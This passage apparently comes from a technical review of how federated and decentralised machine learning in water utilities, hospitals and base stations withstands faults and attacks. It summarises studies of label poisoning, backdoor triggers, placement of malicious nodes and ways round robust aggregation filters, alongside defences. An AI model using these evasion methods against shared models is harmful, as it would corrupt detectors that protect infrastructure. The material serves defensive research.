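These limits allow for nodes that send any update at all, but many unintentional faults are milder. If a technician labels some attacks as normal, the readings are still genuine and the training software still works, so the error in the update is limited.

*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that when honest nodes' data differ enough, the guaranteed limit on error from wrong labels is lower for the plain average than for the robust rules it studies. For example, if 30% of nodes have wrong labels, the limit for the trimmed mean is roughly six times the limit for the average.

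They also trained image-recognition models with ten nodes, one of which had wrong labels. When each node held only one kind of image, all the rules lost accuracy, but the average was the most accurate. When the nodes held similar images, the average was the least accurate rule for the simplest model. The right rule therefore depends on how different the plants are. These results don't cover faults that have no natural limit on their size, such as the slipped decimal point in the introduction. A generous cap on the size of updates could limit the damage from such faults while still letting unusual plants contribute.

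In *Federated Learning in Adversarial Environments*, Huang, Otal and Canbaz (2024) used real hardware to test the effect of wrong training labels. A Raspberry Pi acted as the server for three to five small Nvidia computers, which learned to detect intrusions in traffic that used DNP3, a widely used industrial control protocol. The team gave one computer wrong labels for 70% of its examples in six of the 11 traffic categories.

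The shared model reached about 70% accuracy without wrong labels. Wrong labels lowered its final accuracy slightly, and by less with four or five computers than with three. This suggests that averaging can limit the harm from random labelling mistakes even in a tiny federation. The experiment also shows that cheap devices can do the training. But the computers trained on a recorded dataset of only 7,326 examples, and the team tested no defences, so it doesn't show that the detector is ready to protect a plant.

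Sensor drift can do more damage. Nijsse and colleagues used recordings from SWaT, a small working treatment plant built for research. Between the recording of normal operation and the later one with attacks, readings from the plant's chemical analysers shifted by up to 18 times their normal spread, as reagents ran low and probes became dirty. Because of this drift and a scaling error in the software, only 16% of the readings the detector flagged belonged to real attacks.

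After the team removed the analysers from the data and corrected the scaling, the detector's F1 score rose from 0.27 to 0.76. This score combines the share of flagged readings that are real attacks with the share of attack readings the detector finds. However, the detector can no longer catch problems that appear only in the analyser readings. In a federation, a plant whose analysers drift would probably send unusual updates, and a filter might treat it as an attacker when it needs maintenance.

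### Checking the training data against physics

Nijsse and colleagues propose checking each plant's training data instead of comparing its update with the others. Their method uses two kinds of physical rule. One links equipment to flow: a running pump should move about its usual amount of water, and a stopped pump should move none. The other is a balance for each tank:

change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time / area of the tank

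For example, if a tank with a cross-section of 10 square metres receives 36 cubic metres of water per hour and releases 18, its level should rise by 2.5 millimetres in five seconds. If the recorded level instead falls by 5 millimetres, at least one reading is wrong or some water has left the tank unmetered.

Software derives the rules and their tolerances from a clean recording of the plant. Each row of a plant's training data contains all the readings from one moment. If more than 1% of the rows break a rule, the server rejects the plant's update for that round.

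The plant can prove that it passes without revealing its data. It first sends the server a cryptographic fingerprint of a batch of 1,024 rows, which prevents the plant from changing the rows later. The server then selects 32 rows at random, and the plant returns a zero-knowledge proof that these rows belong to the batch and that at most one breaks a rule. On a laptop-class processor, the proof took 12 seconds to create and 0.29 seconds to check.

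In the team's tests, honest batches passed 98.5% of the time, and the method caught 99.8% of batches with a replayed attack, in which about 23% of the rows broke a rule. The sample is less reliable near the permitted limit of 1%. A batch in which 2% of the rows break a rule would still pass about 87% of the time. If ten honest plants each have a 98.5% chance of passing, at least one fails in about 14% of rounds. Missing one round does little harm, but the federation shouldn't expel a plant for a single failure.

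### What the physical check caught

The team used data from two physical testbeds, SWaT and the water distribution network WADI, and from BATADAL, a simulated city network. The main test divided SWaT's normal recording into ten periods and treated each as a separate plant. Three of the ten plants were malicious and added recorded attack data to their training data as if it were normal. The attackers knew the rules and adjusted their false data to satisfy them as far as possible.

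The table covers only runs in which the attack reduced detection by at least one percentage point. The third column shows how much less often the detector flagged readings from the targeted attacks when there was no physical check. The last column shows how much of this loss the check prevented, even though the attackers adjusted their data.

| Aggregation rule | Poisoned updates accepted without the check | Detection lost (percentage points) | Loss prevented by the check |
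|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 100% | 11.7 | 82% |
| Median | 100% | 6.2 | 68% |
| Norm bounding | 100% | 8.2 | 92% |
| Trimmed mean | 34% | 7.0 | 77% |
| FLTrust | 22% | 2.2 | 63% |
| Krum | 0% | 8.4 | 29% |

Krum rejected every poisoned update but still lost 8.4 points because it uses only one plant's update per round. For the other five rules together, the check prevented 78% of the loss (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%). Much of this came from forcing the attackers to adjust their data, which weakened the poison. That effect prevented 55% of the loss even if the server rejected nothing. The server accepted 38 of the 60 adjusted batches.

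These percentages make the detector look better than it was, because even without poisoning it missed four fifths of the readings from the targeted attacks. Across all 20 runs with averaging, it flagged 19.8% of those readings when only honest plants took part, 13.3% after poisoning, and 18.6% with the check. The overall F1 score was 0.771 without poisoning and 0.773 with it, so an operator who monitored only that score would not have noticed the poisoning. A federation therefore needs to measure detection separately for each type of attack.

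The check accepted all 25 honest sets of training data from SWaT, WADI and BATADAL, but the margin was fairly small. In the worst set, 0.51% of rows broke a rule, so a limit of 0.5% would have excluded it. A limit of 2% would have let through nearly all the adjusted false batches.

This result also provides little evidence about plants with different equipment, because all the simulated SWaT plants were copies of one plant. In a real federation, each plant would need its own rules, based on its own clean recording. If an attacker were already inside the plant when it made the recording, the rules could be wrong from the start.

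### What the check misses

The check can detect only false data that contradict the plant's meters. On SWaT, five rules covered 12 of the 35 recorded attacks, and nine rules covered 20. The team added the larger set after the smaller one had missed a ten-hour attack, so coverage may be lower for new attacks. On WADI, the rules covered only three of 14 attacks because the network doesn't measure all the water its customers use. On BATADAL, all the adjusted batches passed. A testbed with a boiler and steam turbine had so few usable rules that the check accepted everything.

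False data that satisfy the rules also pass. An attacker can rearrange segments of genuine recordings so that the physics is wrong only where they join, which affected less than 0.4% of rows in the tests. Some of the adjusted data were still physically absurd, such as a flow meter reading of −62 cubic metres per hour in one batch. A simple limit on readings would catch this, but an attacker who knew the limit could stay within it. To detect genuine readings that someone has moved or replayed, the plant would need a secure record of when and where each reading was made.

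The biggest gap is that the proof covers the data but not the training. A malicious plant can submit honest data for the check and then train on different data, or train on the honest data and alter the update afterwards. In the tests, the check accepted every update that was altered after training. With plain averaging, reversing the updates reduced detection of the targeted attacks by 7.1 percentage points, and enlarging them reduced it by 8.8.

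Update filtering is therefore still necessary. In a smaller set of runs, FLTrust, which uses clean reference data at the server, limited the loss to at most 2.0 points for both false data and altered updates. But the reference data came from the same plant as the training data, and a server for ten different utilities would need clean data that represent all of them. If the reference data came only from conventional plants, FLTrust might give little weight to updates from the plant with reverse osmosis. The physical check avoids this problem because it compares each plant only with its own equipment.

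### Hiding updates and inspecting them

Utilities also have reasons to hide their updates. Pinto and colleagues warn that updates can reveal details of the training data, especially when there are few participants. In electricity metering, for example, an attacker could infer a facility's consumption pattern and use it to choose a target.

Secure aggregation prevents this by hiding the individual updates, but the usual forms of the median, Krum and FLTrust need access to them. Nijsse and colleagues cite methods that let a node prove its hidden update is below a maximum size. The size limit reduces crude faults, but the proof doesn't show whether the update moves the model in a harmful direction.

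Pinto and colleagues note that the noise added by differential privacy can hide subtle anomalies, and the problem is greater with few nodes. If the server adds noise with a typical size of 1.0 to the total, the average changes by about 0.0002 across 5,000 phones but by about 0.1 across ten utilities, which is as much as the reverse-osmosis plant contributed in the earlier example.

The physical check works without showing the server the readings or the individual updates. However, its proof requires the server to have the rules, which reveal something about the plant's layout. The server also receives only a pass or fail result for the batch, so it can't distinguish a worn flow meter from deliberate poisoning. The plant can run the same rules on its own data to find the cause, but the server's operator would have to trust the plant's explanation.

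Nijsse and colleagues suggest occasional audits, in which a plant reveals its data for a selected round and an auditor repeats the training to check whether the update came from those data. Ten utilities could write these audits into their contract and appoint an independent auditor, so that the other members never see the readings. The auditor could also examine plants that repeatedly fail the check before the federation excludes them.

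## Learning without a central server

The ten water utilities would still need somebody to run their server, and competitors may not agree on who that should be. The operator chooses the aggregation rule and may see every update. Training also stops if the server fails. Removing the server avoids these problems, but it also removes the one place where an engineer could compare all the updates.

### Swarm learning among simulated hospitals

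Hospitals have a similar problem, because privacy law often stops them from pooling patient data. Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues (2021) proposed swarm learning to address this in *Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning*. Only organisations authorised in advance can take part, and they enrol through a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. Each member trains the model on its own data until it is time to merge. The members then elect a leader to merge their parameters before the next round begins. As *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* points out, the leader is still a server, but the role passes from member to member.

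The team tested this with gene activity measurements from more than 16,400 blood samples across 127 clinical studies, and with more than 95,000 chest X-rays. The models learned to recognise leukaemia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and several lung conditions. The researchers divided the data among three to 32 nodes, often unevenly, so that some nodes had few patients with the disease.

In the leukaemia tests, the merged model was more accurate than any model a node trained alone, and it matched or nearly matched one trained on all the data in one place. Splitting three tuberculosis nodes into six smaller ones made each node's own model worse but not the merged model.

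The hospitals were simulated, with all the nodes running on two servers made by Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The company employed some of the researchers and supplies the swarm learning software. The results are good evidence that merging helps when data are scarce and uneven, but much weaker evidence of how well the system handles slow connections or dishonest members.

### What the blockchain secures

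Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues write that the blockchain provides robust measures against dishonest participants, but the main text of their article reports no tests with poisoned updates. The blockchain controls who may join and who merges the updates next, and its record can later help investigators establish who took part in a round.

None of this shows whether an update is sound. A blockchain would have accepted station A's update with the misplaced decimal point, because A is a genuine member. The swarm software can also merge updates by taking their median, which is more robust than the averages used in the study.

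A faulty leader can corrupt a round too, by returning something other than the correct average. Rotating the role limits how many rounds one faulty leader controls, but it also gives every faulty member a turn as leader. The other members can detect the error only if they receive the individual updates and repeat the calculation.

### Gossip averaging and the speed of agreement

Swarm learning links every member directly to every other, according to *Privacy-preserving decentralized learning methods for biomedical applications*. That is practical for ten organisations, but 1,000 base stations would need almost 500,000 links. Gossip learning needs only links between neighbours. Its averaging step is

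new model of node i = w_i1 × model 1 + w_i2 × model 2 + …

The weight is zero for any node that is not a neighbour. The table of all the weights is the mixing matrix. For three stations in a line, it could look like this:

| | A's model | B's model | C's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model at A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| New model at B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| New model at C | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Each row adds up to one, so every new model is an average. Each column also adds up to one, so all stations have equal influence in the long run. If A and C instead gave equal weight to themselves and to B, as in the introductory example, B would have 3/7 of the influence and the other two 2/7 each, because B is in the middle.

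How quickly the nodes agree depends on how well the network is connected. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) measures how well it is connected by the algebraic connectivity, a number calculated from the links and their weights. This number is zero if the network is in two pieces, and low if only a few links join two large parts. The following figures are for 100 nodes, each of which takes an equal average of its own value and its neighbours' values, except that the two end nodes of the line give their own value a weight of 2/3. The connectivity is calculated with a weight of 1 for each link.

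| Network | Links | Connectivity | Rounds to halve the slowest-fading disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 99 | 0.001 | 2,107 |
| Ring | 100 | 0.004 | 527 |
| Ten-by-ten grid with joined edges (torus) | 200 | 0.38 | 9 |
| Every node linked to every other | 4,950 | 100 | full agreement after one |

Disagreement between opposite sides of the ring fades slowest, because information has to pass through dozens of nodes to cross it. Doubling the number of links to form a torus makes agreement about 60 times faster.

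### One bad node in a ring of 100

Suppose all 100 nodes in the ring hold a parameter of 1.0, but one bad node sends −20 instead. A server that averaged all the models would get 0.79. In the ring, each neighbour of the bad node averages only its own model and those of the two nodes next to it. The bad node's value therefore has a weight of one third instead of 1%, and the average is (1 + 1 − 20)/3, or −6. After the next exchange, the nodes two steps away hold −1.33, although they received nothing directly from the bad node.

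If every node takes the median of the three models instead, the two neighbours stay at 1.0. A second bad node can defeat this defence, depending on where it is:

| Position of the two bad nodes | Honest nodes with a bad neighbour | Largest bad share of an honest node's inputs | Honest nodes that remain connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 2 | 1/3 | all 98, in one line |
| One honest node between them | 3 | 2/3 | 97, with one node cut off |
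| Opposite each other | 4 | 1/3 | two separate lines of 49 |

In every case, 2% of the nodes are bad, but the node between two bad ones now has a median of −20 and no honest neighbour to correct it. An operator therefore has to limit the number of bad nodes around each honest node as well as the total.

The median also slows learning among honest nodes in a ring. If neighbouring nodes hold 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the node at 0.9 takes the median of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 and stays at 0.9. Such gradual differences can persist indefinitely.

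### How many bad neighbours a network can withstand

Let b be the largest total weight of bad neighbours around any honest node, and let μ be the connectivity of the honest nodes once the bad ones are removed. Gaucher and colleagues proved that if 2b is at least μ, no method can guarantee, for every network with those two values, that an exchange brings the honest nodes closer to their true average.

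Three linked nodes, A, B and C, illustrate the limit. A holds 0, B holds 10, and C is bad. C reports 0 to A and 10 to B. A cannot determine from these values whether B or C is the bad node. If it is B, the honest nodes already agree on 0 and A should not move. B has the same reason to stay at 10. If both stay, neither gets closer to their true average of 5. A central server would make it harder for C to send conflicting values, because each node would have to send the server a single update.

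When every node is linked to every other, the limit means that fewer than a third can be bad. Gaucher and colleagues also designed a practical rule with a proven guarantee when 4b is less than μ, which allows just under a fifth. With 100 nodes, the theoretical limit is 33 bad ones, and their rule is guaranteed to tolerate 19. An earlier method they cite was guaranteed to tolerate only about one. With a trusted server, the median tolerates 49.

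Under this rule, each node measures how far its neighbours' models are from its own and shrinks the largest differences. If at most one neighbour is bad, the node shrinks the largest difference to match the second largest. For example, a node at 1.0 whose neighbours send 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and −20 treats the −20 as 0.8, so the bad neighbour has no more influence than the honest one that sent 0.8.

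The ring falls far outside these guarantees. With one bad node, b is 1, but the connectivity of the remaining line of 99 nodes is only about 0.001. An operator therefore can't rely on this kind of guarantee in a ring. Some methods might still work there, since the limit is for the worst network with the same b and connectivity.

Even when the guarantee holds, more exchanges can make the result worse. Each exchange brings the honest nodes' models closer together but also lets the bad nodes shift the honest nodes' average a little, and these shifts add up. In a poorly connected network, the honest nodes may closely agree on a model that is further from the truth than their original ones, so close agreement is not evidence that the model is good.

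### Which nodes are bad

*Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) measured how much the position of bad nodes matters. It simulated 50 nodes, five of them bad, that learned to recognise handwritten digits over 30 rounds. It compared six types of network, averaging roughly four to five links per node, and several ways of choosing the five bad nodes.

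The exposure score adds up how much of the bad nodes' influence reaches the average honest node over all the rounds, including what arrives through other nodes. In the ring of 100 nodes, a bad node's influence on its neighbour is 1/3 after one exchange and 2/9 after two, for a total of 5/9. For a node two steps away, the total is 1/9. The calculation requires only the mixing matrix and the number of rounds, so it can be done without training a model.

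In one test, the bad nodes planted a backdoor that made the model misread any digit with a small white square in the corner. The table gives the backdoor's average success rate at honest nodes.

| Network | Random positions | Nodes with the most links | Positions with high exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tight groups joined in a ring | 38.6% | 37.0% | 44.0% |
| Ten tight groups with more links between them | 41.4% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
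| Links only between nearby nodes | 32.3% | 29.3% | 48.9% |
| Five loose communities | 27.2% | 56.0% | 64.7% |
| A few hubs with many links | 19.7% | 49.6% | 59.5% |
| A dense core and a sparse periphery | 17.0% | 50.4% | 60.6% |

In the network with a core, choosing high-exposure positions instead of random ones more than tripled the success rate. Each figure averages only five runs, and some vary by ten percentage points or more, but the gap between the two kinds of position in the last three rows is much larger.

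The third row is probably the most relevant to radio masts, which mainly affect neighbouring masts. In that row, the nodes with the most links were no more dangerous than randomly chosen ones, so an operator who protected only the most-linked nodes would have protected the wrong ones.

The position of the bad nodes made less difference when the attack targeted overall accuracy. Honest nodes lost 13 to 20 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the network, when the bad nodes were placed at random, and about 21 points when they were in high-exposure positions. The bad nodes in this attack added an error 64 times the size of their own initial model, which a simple size limit would have caught.

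How well a defence appeared to work also depended on where the bad nodes were. Gabrielli and Tolomei tested BALANCE, a robust rule under which each node ignores models too far from its own, with four bad nodes out of 20. With the bad nodes placed as in the original BALANCE study, the backdoor worked 16.0% of the time in a ring and 39.2% in a random network. With the bad nodes in high-exposure positions, it worked 82.4% and 99.8% of the time. Testing only one arrangement of bad nodes can therefore overstate how well a defence works.

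The simulated attacker knew the whole network, and the honest nodes had similar data, so the exact figures may differ in real infrastructure. But operators know their own networks and could calculate the same score to decide which nodes to secure first and which positions to include in their tests.

### Is learning safer without the server?

The strongest arguments for removing the server are that the other nodes in a well-connected network can continue if one fails, and that no single organisation controls the model. Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues make both arguments for swarm learning.

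Many supporters of decentralised learning also claim that it protects privacy better than learning through a central server. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) dispute this in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*. With a server, an ordinary participant receives only the combined model, but in gossip learning it receives each neighbour's model separately. Until the nodes' models converge on a common model, each one reflects mainly the data of its owner and nearby nodes.

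Pasquini and colleagues use a line of nodes to show how passing through other nodes dilutes an update. The second node's update reaches the first with a weight of 1/2, while the fifth node's passes through three others and arrives with a weight of only 1/54. In simulations with image-recognition models, an attacker could tell whether a particular image was in a neighbour's training data more accurately than an ordinary participant could when a central server coordinated the learning.

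Adding links dilutes each node's data more quickly, but it also lets an attacker receive more models and compare them. If the attacker is linked to all of a victim's neighbours, it can work out the victim's contribution and reconstruct some of its training images. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that gossip learning can at best match the privacy of learning with a server, and that doing so cancels its advantages.

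The same team makes a similar claim about robustness in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* (Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso, 2023). They simulated eight honest nodes and one malicious node learning to recognise handwritten digits. The honest nodes limited how far any neighbour could shift their model. When the nodes were connected in a torus and the ninth did no harm, the honest nodes reached about 84% to 87% accuracy. In one attack, the malicious node exploited its knowledge of the others' updates and sent each neighbour something different. This reduced accuracy to 9.8%, no better than guessing among ten digits. Another attack isolated a single victim, whose accuracy fell to 9% to 15%, while the other nodes kept 49% to 62%.

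These attacks rely on the strong assumption that the bad node can read every message in the network. The network was also hard to defend, because a three-by-three torus with one bad node has b = 1 and μ = 2, which is exactly where the guarantees of Gaucher and colleagues end. The result shows that a published defence can fail completely in a small network, but it is weaker evidence that serverless learning is always less robust.

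Both comparisons also depend on the server being honest. A dishonest server can read the updates, unless secure aggregation hides them, and can send every participant a bad model. Without a server, participants no longer have to trust one powerful organisation, but each has to trust its neighbours more. Ten utilities that can agree on an independent auditor could probably also appoint a trustworthy server operator, so they would gain little from gossip learning. Rival companies that can't agree on anyone have a better reason to accept its risks.

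The lack of a global view is harder to remedy. Each node can compare only the models it receives, and Bouhaddi and Adi warn in *Robust Peer-to-Peer Machine Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* that coalitions of bad nodes can support one another's updates to get past such local checks. A shared ledger could help in part. If every node had to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its model there before sending it, neighbours could check that they had all received the same model. An attacker could then no longer send different models to different neighbours, but it could still send the same bad model to everyone.

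Results about gossip averaging may not hold for other serverless methods. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning*, argue that how nodes train matters more than whether they have a server. In gossip learning, nodes train separately and then average their models, whereas in other methods they solve one optimisation problem jointly.

### Lost links, partitions and late updates

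Networks also fail without an attacker, and the studies above barely cover such failures. Pasquini and colleagues assume that no participant drops out between rounds, and Gabrielli and Tolomei assume that the links never change. The following examples apply the averaging formula to simple faults and are not measurements.

If one link in the ring of 100 nodes breaks, the ring becomes a line. All the nodes are still connected, but the disagreement that shrinks most slowly now takes about 2,100 rounds to halve instead of 527. An operator who checks only whether every node can still reach the others would miss this fourfold slowdown.

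A single lost message can also shift the result. Suppose one node holds 0 and another holds 10, and they average with each other. If both messages arrive, both nodes move to 5. If only the second node's message arrives, the first moves to 5 and the second stays at 10. Their next successful exchange brings both to 7.5 instead of 5, so the second node has gained influence because a message was lost. To prevent this, each pair could confirm that both messages have arrived before either node changes its model.

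If a second link in the ring breaks, the network splits into two parts, which is called a partition. Each part continues to train on its own data, so the nodes in one part might settle at 0.8 and those in the other at 1.3. Neither part has the authoritative version of the model, whereas a node cut off from a central server would miss some rounds and download the current model when it returned.

Repairing the link may not fix the model, because the models of two parts that have trained separately for a long time may differ so much that their average is a bad model, as with the two digit networks in the introduction. A robust rule that makes nodes ignore models too far from their own can also prolong the split, since nodes on either side of the repaired link may treat each other as attackers.

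When a partition splits a system that elects a leader, each part may elect its own, and two versions of the model then develop. Requiring a majority of all members for an election prevents this, but the smaller part has to stop merging updates until the link returns, which leaves its members with an older model.

When a neighbour's update is late, a node can either wait for it or continue with the neighbour's old model. If every node waits, one stalled node stops its two neighbours in the ring, then the nodes next to them, and within about 50 rounds all 100 are waiting. If the nodes continue, a late node can hold its neighbours back. When two nodes have reached 0.95 and a late neighbour's model is still at 0.60, averaging the three gives 0.83, and this keeps happening if the node is always late. Delayed reports made drivers swing between two roads, but late models cannot make the averaging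 itself swing ever more widely, because an average always lies between its inputs.

*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) lists several methods that let nodes train without waiting for one another, but notes that these methods make secure aggregation harder. A simpler precaution is to attach the round number to each model so that neighbours can give old models less weight. However, this weighting also reduces the influence of nodes with poor connections, which may be the rural stations whose data the others lack.

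Detecting a partition requires information from the whole network. In the example, every node in one part holds 0.8 and every node in the other holds 1.3, so nodes joined by a working link agree exactly. An operator who averaged the differences across the links would get zero and conclude that training had finished. A monitoring service that collects a few test results from every node would detect the split. The service is a central component, but training can continue if it fails. After a long partition, the operator can use the same test data to compare the two models with their average before allowing the nodes to merge again.

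## Base stations that share a learned policy

Base stations that average a learned policy change how they transmit, whereas nodes that average a forecasting model change only their predictions. Because the stations' signals interfere with one another, a fault can spread through radio interference and through the policy updates at the same time.

Most of the theory covers agents that each act in their own environment, as in the definition in *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Neighbouring base stations share one environment, so guarantees proved for separate environments may not hold for them.

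### Twenty-five stations and their eavesdroppers

Tashman, Cherkaoui and Hamouda (2025), in *Federated Learning-based MARL for Strengthening Physical-Layer Security in B5G Networks*, simulated 25 base stations, each with four users and an eavesdropper in its cell. The stations learned to set their transmission power so that users could receive data that the eavesdropper could not. The measure of success for each user is

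secrecy rate = data rate at the user − data rate at the eavesdropper (or zero, if that is negative)

A data rate here is log₂(1 + r), where r is the ratio of the signal's strength to interference plus noise. If r is 15 at the user and 3 at the eavesdropper, the rates are 4 and 2, and the secrecy rate is their difference, 2. Doubling the power doubles both ratios and the interference that this signal causes in neighbouring cells, but it raises the secrecy rate only to about 2.15.

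Each station

- observes the quality of its radio channels to the users and to the eavesdropper, along with its previous power settings and secrecy rates;
- chooses one of ten power levels for each user;
- receives a reward that adds its own users' secrecy rates to the data rates in neighbouring cells, which discourages it from drowning them out;
- sends the parameters of its neural network to a server, which averages them and returns the result.

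Stations that shared parameters achieved a higher total secrecy rate than stations that learned alone. Frequent sharing worked better than occasional sharing, though the frequency made little difference when there were only a few stations. Adding stations or users lowered secrecy because interference increased.

Tashman and colleagues assume that each station knows its channel to the eavesdropper. This makes the task easier than it would be in practice, because the eavesdropper only listens and so gives a real station no signal from which to measure that channel. They also tested no faults. Every station sent honest updates, measured its channels correctly and transmitted at the power it had chosen. Because the reward depends on data rates in other cells, a neighbour that reported false rates could mislead a station's learning without sending a bad update.

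### Why honest updates look suspicious

In supervised learning, every training example comes with the right answer. A base station learns only how well its chosen action turned out, and that depends partly on luck. A common way to compute a policy update is

update = average over all trials of (reward − baseline) × (direction that makes the chosen action more likely)

The baseline is a typical reward, so actions that do better than usual become more likely.

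Suppose a station chooses between high and low power with equal probability. High power earns 1.2 on average and low power 1.0, but moving users and passing lorries make each reward vary by about ±1. If the policy uses a logistic function to turn its parameter into a probability, and the baseline is 1.1, the correct update is 0.05. After 100 trials, the typical random error is also 0.05, so about one honest station in six will send a negative update, or about four of the 25 in the simulation. An attacker who reverses the sign of the correct update and sends −0.05 is hard to distinguish from these stations.

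With 10,000 trials the random error falls to 0.005, and the false update is easy to detect. But a station that makes one choice per second needs almost three hours to run that many trials. The server then changes the policy, and the station has to start collecting again because its old data came from the old policy.

The shared policy affects the data that the stations later train on, whereas an image classifier that gets worse still trains on the same images. If a bad update makes all 25 stations transmit at higher power, they will all then collect data from a network with more interference. Honest updates will look different from last week's, so the server can't judge new updates by comparing them with those. A station with a stuck transmitter could also make its neighbours' updates look suspicious, since they are computed from measurements that include its interference.

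A node can send a harmful update even when its software works correctly, as with data poisoning on phones. Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023), in *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, studied nodes whose observations or rewards are false. They give the example of an attacker who buys a participating device and feeds its sensors false signals. In their simulations, one such node lowered the performance of policies shared by three or four nodes when updates were combined by plain averaging. The damage was obvious in some tasks and slight in others.

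Random errors in the rewards did much less harm than deliberate ones, especially with the stronger of the two learning algorithms, because the honest nodes outweighed them. This is only partly reassuring for a radio network, because an accidental fault, such as a badly calibrated power meter, can produce readings that are always wrong in the same direction.

### A filter that allows for noise

*Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes an early method for filtering out bad updates. The method assumes that every honest update is within some distance d of the correct one, so any two honest updates are at most 2d apart. The server finds the updates that are within 2d of more than half of all updates, picks a central one among them, and accepts every update within 2d of it. If fewer than half the nodes are bad, honest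 updates pass, and any bad update that also passes is at most 3d from the correct one.

This limits the damage but does not catch a subtle attacker, because the false update in the example would pass easily. The server therefore first applies a stricter test, with a limit that shrinks as nodes collect more trials and halves when the number of trials quadruples.

Fan and colleagues also proved how much experience each node needs. For K nodes, of which a fraction α are bad, the number of trials per node grows in proportion to

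1/K^(2/3) + α^(4/3)

if one ignores the constants in front of the two terms. For a single honest node the sum is 1. For ten honest nodes it is 0.22, so each needs less than a quarter of the trials. If three of the ten are bad, it is 0.22 + 0.20, or 0.42. With 1,000 nodes and 300 bad ones it is 0.01 + 0.20, or 0.21. More nodes reduce the noise, but they don't help with the bad share.

In one test, ten nodes learned to control a simulated running robot, and three of them sent random numbers, sent reversed updates, or ignored the policy and acted at random. With two ordinary learning methods, the federation did worse than one node learning alone, and the nodes that acted at random stopped it from learning at all. A transmitter that ignores its power commands would have a similar effect, so this fault can occur without an attacker. With the filter, the federation did about as well as ten honest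 nodes.

All ten nodes were identical and worked in separate copies of the same environment. The server also ran its own trials to refine the policy. A mobile operator's server has no cell of its own, so it would need a simulator or test site to run such trials, and neither would match every station in the network.

### Several policies and a vote

Fan and colleagues' filter did not withstand later attacks. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) presents an attack that turns the combined update in a wrong direction, whereas earlier attacks had mainly targeted its size. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, a policy trained with the filter scored 500 without the attack and 101 with it. In a lunar-landing task, the attack reduced the score of a policy trained with the median instead of the filter from 219 to −33. The attacker controlled nine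 of the 30 nodes and knew every node's update. An attacker who knew only the updates from the nodes it controlled still reduced the filter's score on the pole task to 243.

As a defence, Fang and colleagues divide the nodes into groups that never exchange updates. Each group trains its own policy with a robust aggregation rule. When a controller acts, it runs all the policies and takes the action most of them output. With five groups, the score on the pole task returned to 500 under attack. Groups that used plain averaging remained vulnerable.

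The mathematical guarantee is much narrower than these results. The vote is certain to stay the same if the number of bad nodes is no more than

(votes for the winning action − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

In some cases the tie-breaking order reduces the margin by one more vote. If all five policies agree, the guarantee covers two bad nodes, because each can corrupt at most one group, but if the vote is three to two, it covers none. To cover the nine bad nodes in the tests, the system would need at least 19 groups in full agreement. That would leave fewer than two nodes per group and remove most of the benefit of learning together. The good results with five groups are therefore experimental, and the theorem does not explain them.

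The proof covers faults as well as attacks because it classes a node with a broken sensor as bad. But Fang and colleagues did not test corrupted environments because they consider them impractical, a view that the false sensor signals in Ma and colleagues' example make hard to accept. The proof also covers only the choice of action in a given situation, and a hostile base station can still change its neighbours' situation by transmitting at full power.

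*When to Intervene?* (Zheng and Chen, October 2026) describes an attack in a setting the guarantee does not cover. The experiments used 30 nodes in five groups of six, with two bad nodes in each group. The bad nodes behaved normally most of the time and had no information about the other nodes' updates or the defence. They still lowered the average lunar-landing score by 80 to 219 points, depending on the aggregation rule within the groups. On the pole task, the score fell by 111 points with Fan and colleagues' filter and by 9 with the median.

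These figures are uncertain, since each comes from three runs. In one lunar-landing test without groups, the attacked policy even scored 57 points higher than the normal one.

Zheng and Chen also tried to catch the bad nodes by auditing updates. A check of each round rejected only about a third of the bad updates. A version that accumulated evidence over many rounds caught about 98% of them, but it also rejected 23% to 32% of the updates from the 20 honest nodes. The attack still did some damage, and the audit failed the limits the researchers had set in advance. Without an attack, the audit reduced the score to 89% of normal.

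The theoretical paper *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (2026) claims nearly the best possible gain from collaboration, even with adversarial nodes. For radio networks, a test with stations that interfere with one another is more urgent than further theory.

### Seven times the error, or fifty

A shared policy can cause problems even if every node follows the protocol. Suppose 50 base stations share one data link, and each misjudges the capacity it needs by a typical amount σ. If the errors are independent, overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel, and the typical total error is √50 × σ, or about 7σ. If all 50 stations run the same policy and make the same error, the typical total is 50σ. With σ at 10 megabits per second, the link needs a reserve of about 70 megabits per second to cover a typical error in the first case and 500 in the second.

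Real stations with one policy won't err exactly alike, because they observe different conditions. If ρ is the correlation between any two stations' errors, the total for N stations is

σ × √(N + N(N−1)ρ)

| Arrangement of 50 stations | Typical total error |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 7σ |
| Slightly related errors (ρ = 0.1) | 17σ |
| Five groups of ten, identical errors within each group | 22σ |
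| Strongly related errors (ρ = 0.5) | 36σ |
| Identical errors | 50σ |

This comparison assumes that σ is the same in every row, but sharing can reduce it. If the errors come only from a lack of experience, pooling the experience of 50 similar stations makes each error about seven times smaller. Fifty identical errors of σ/7 add up to about 7σ, the same as the typical total for 50 independent errors of σ. Sharing is then clearly worthwhile, because it makes each station far more accurate without increasing the total error.

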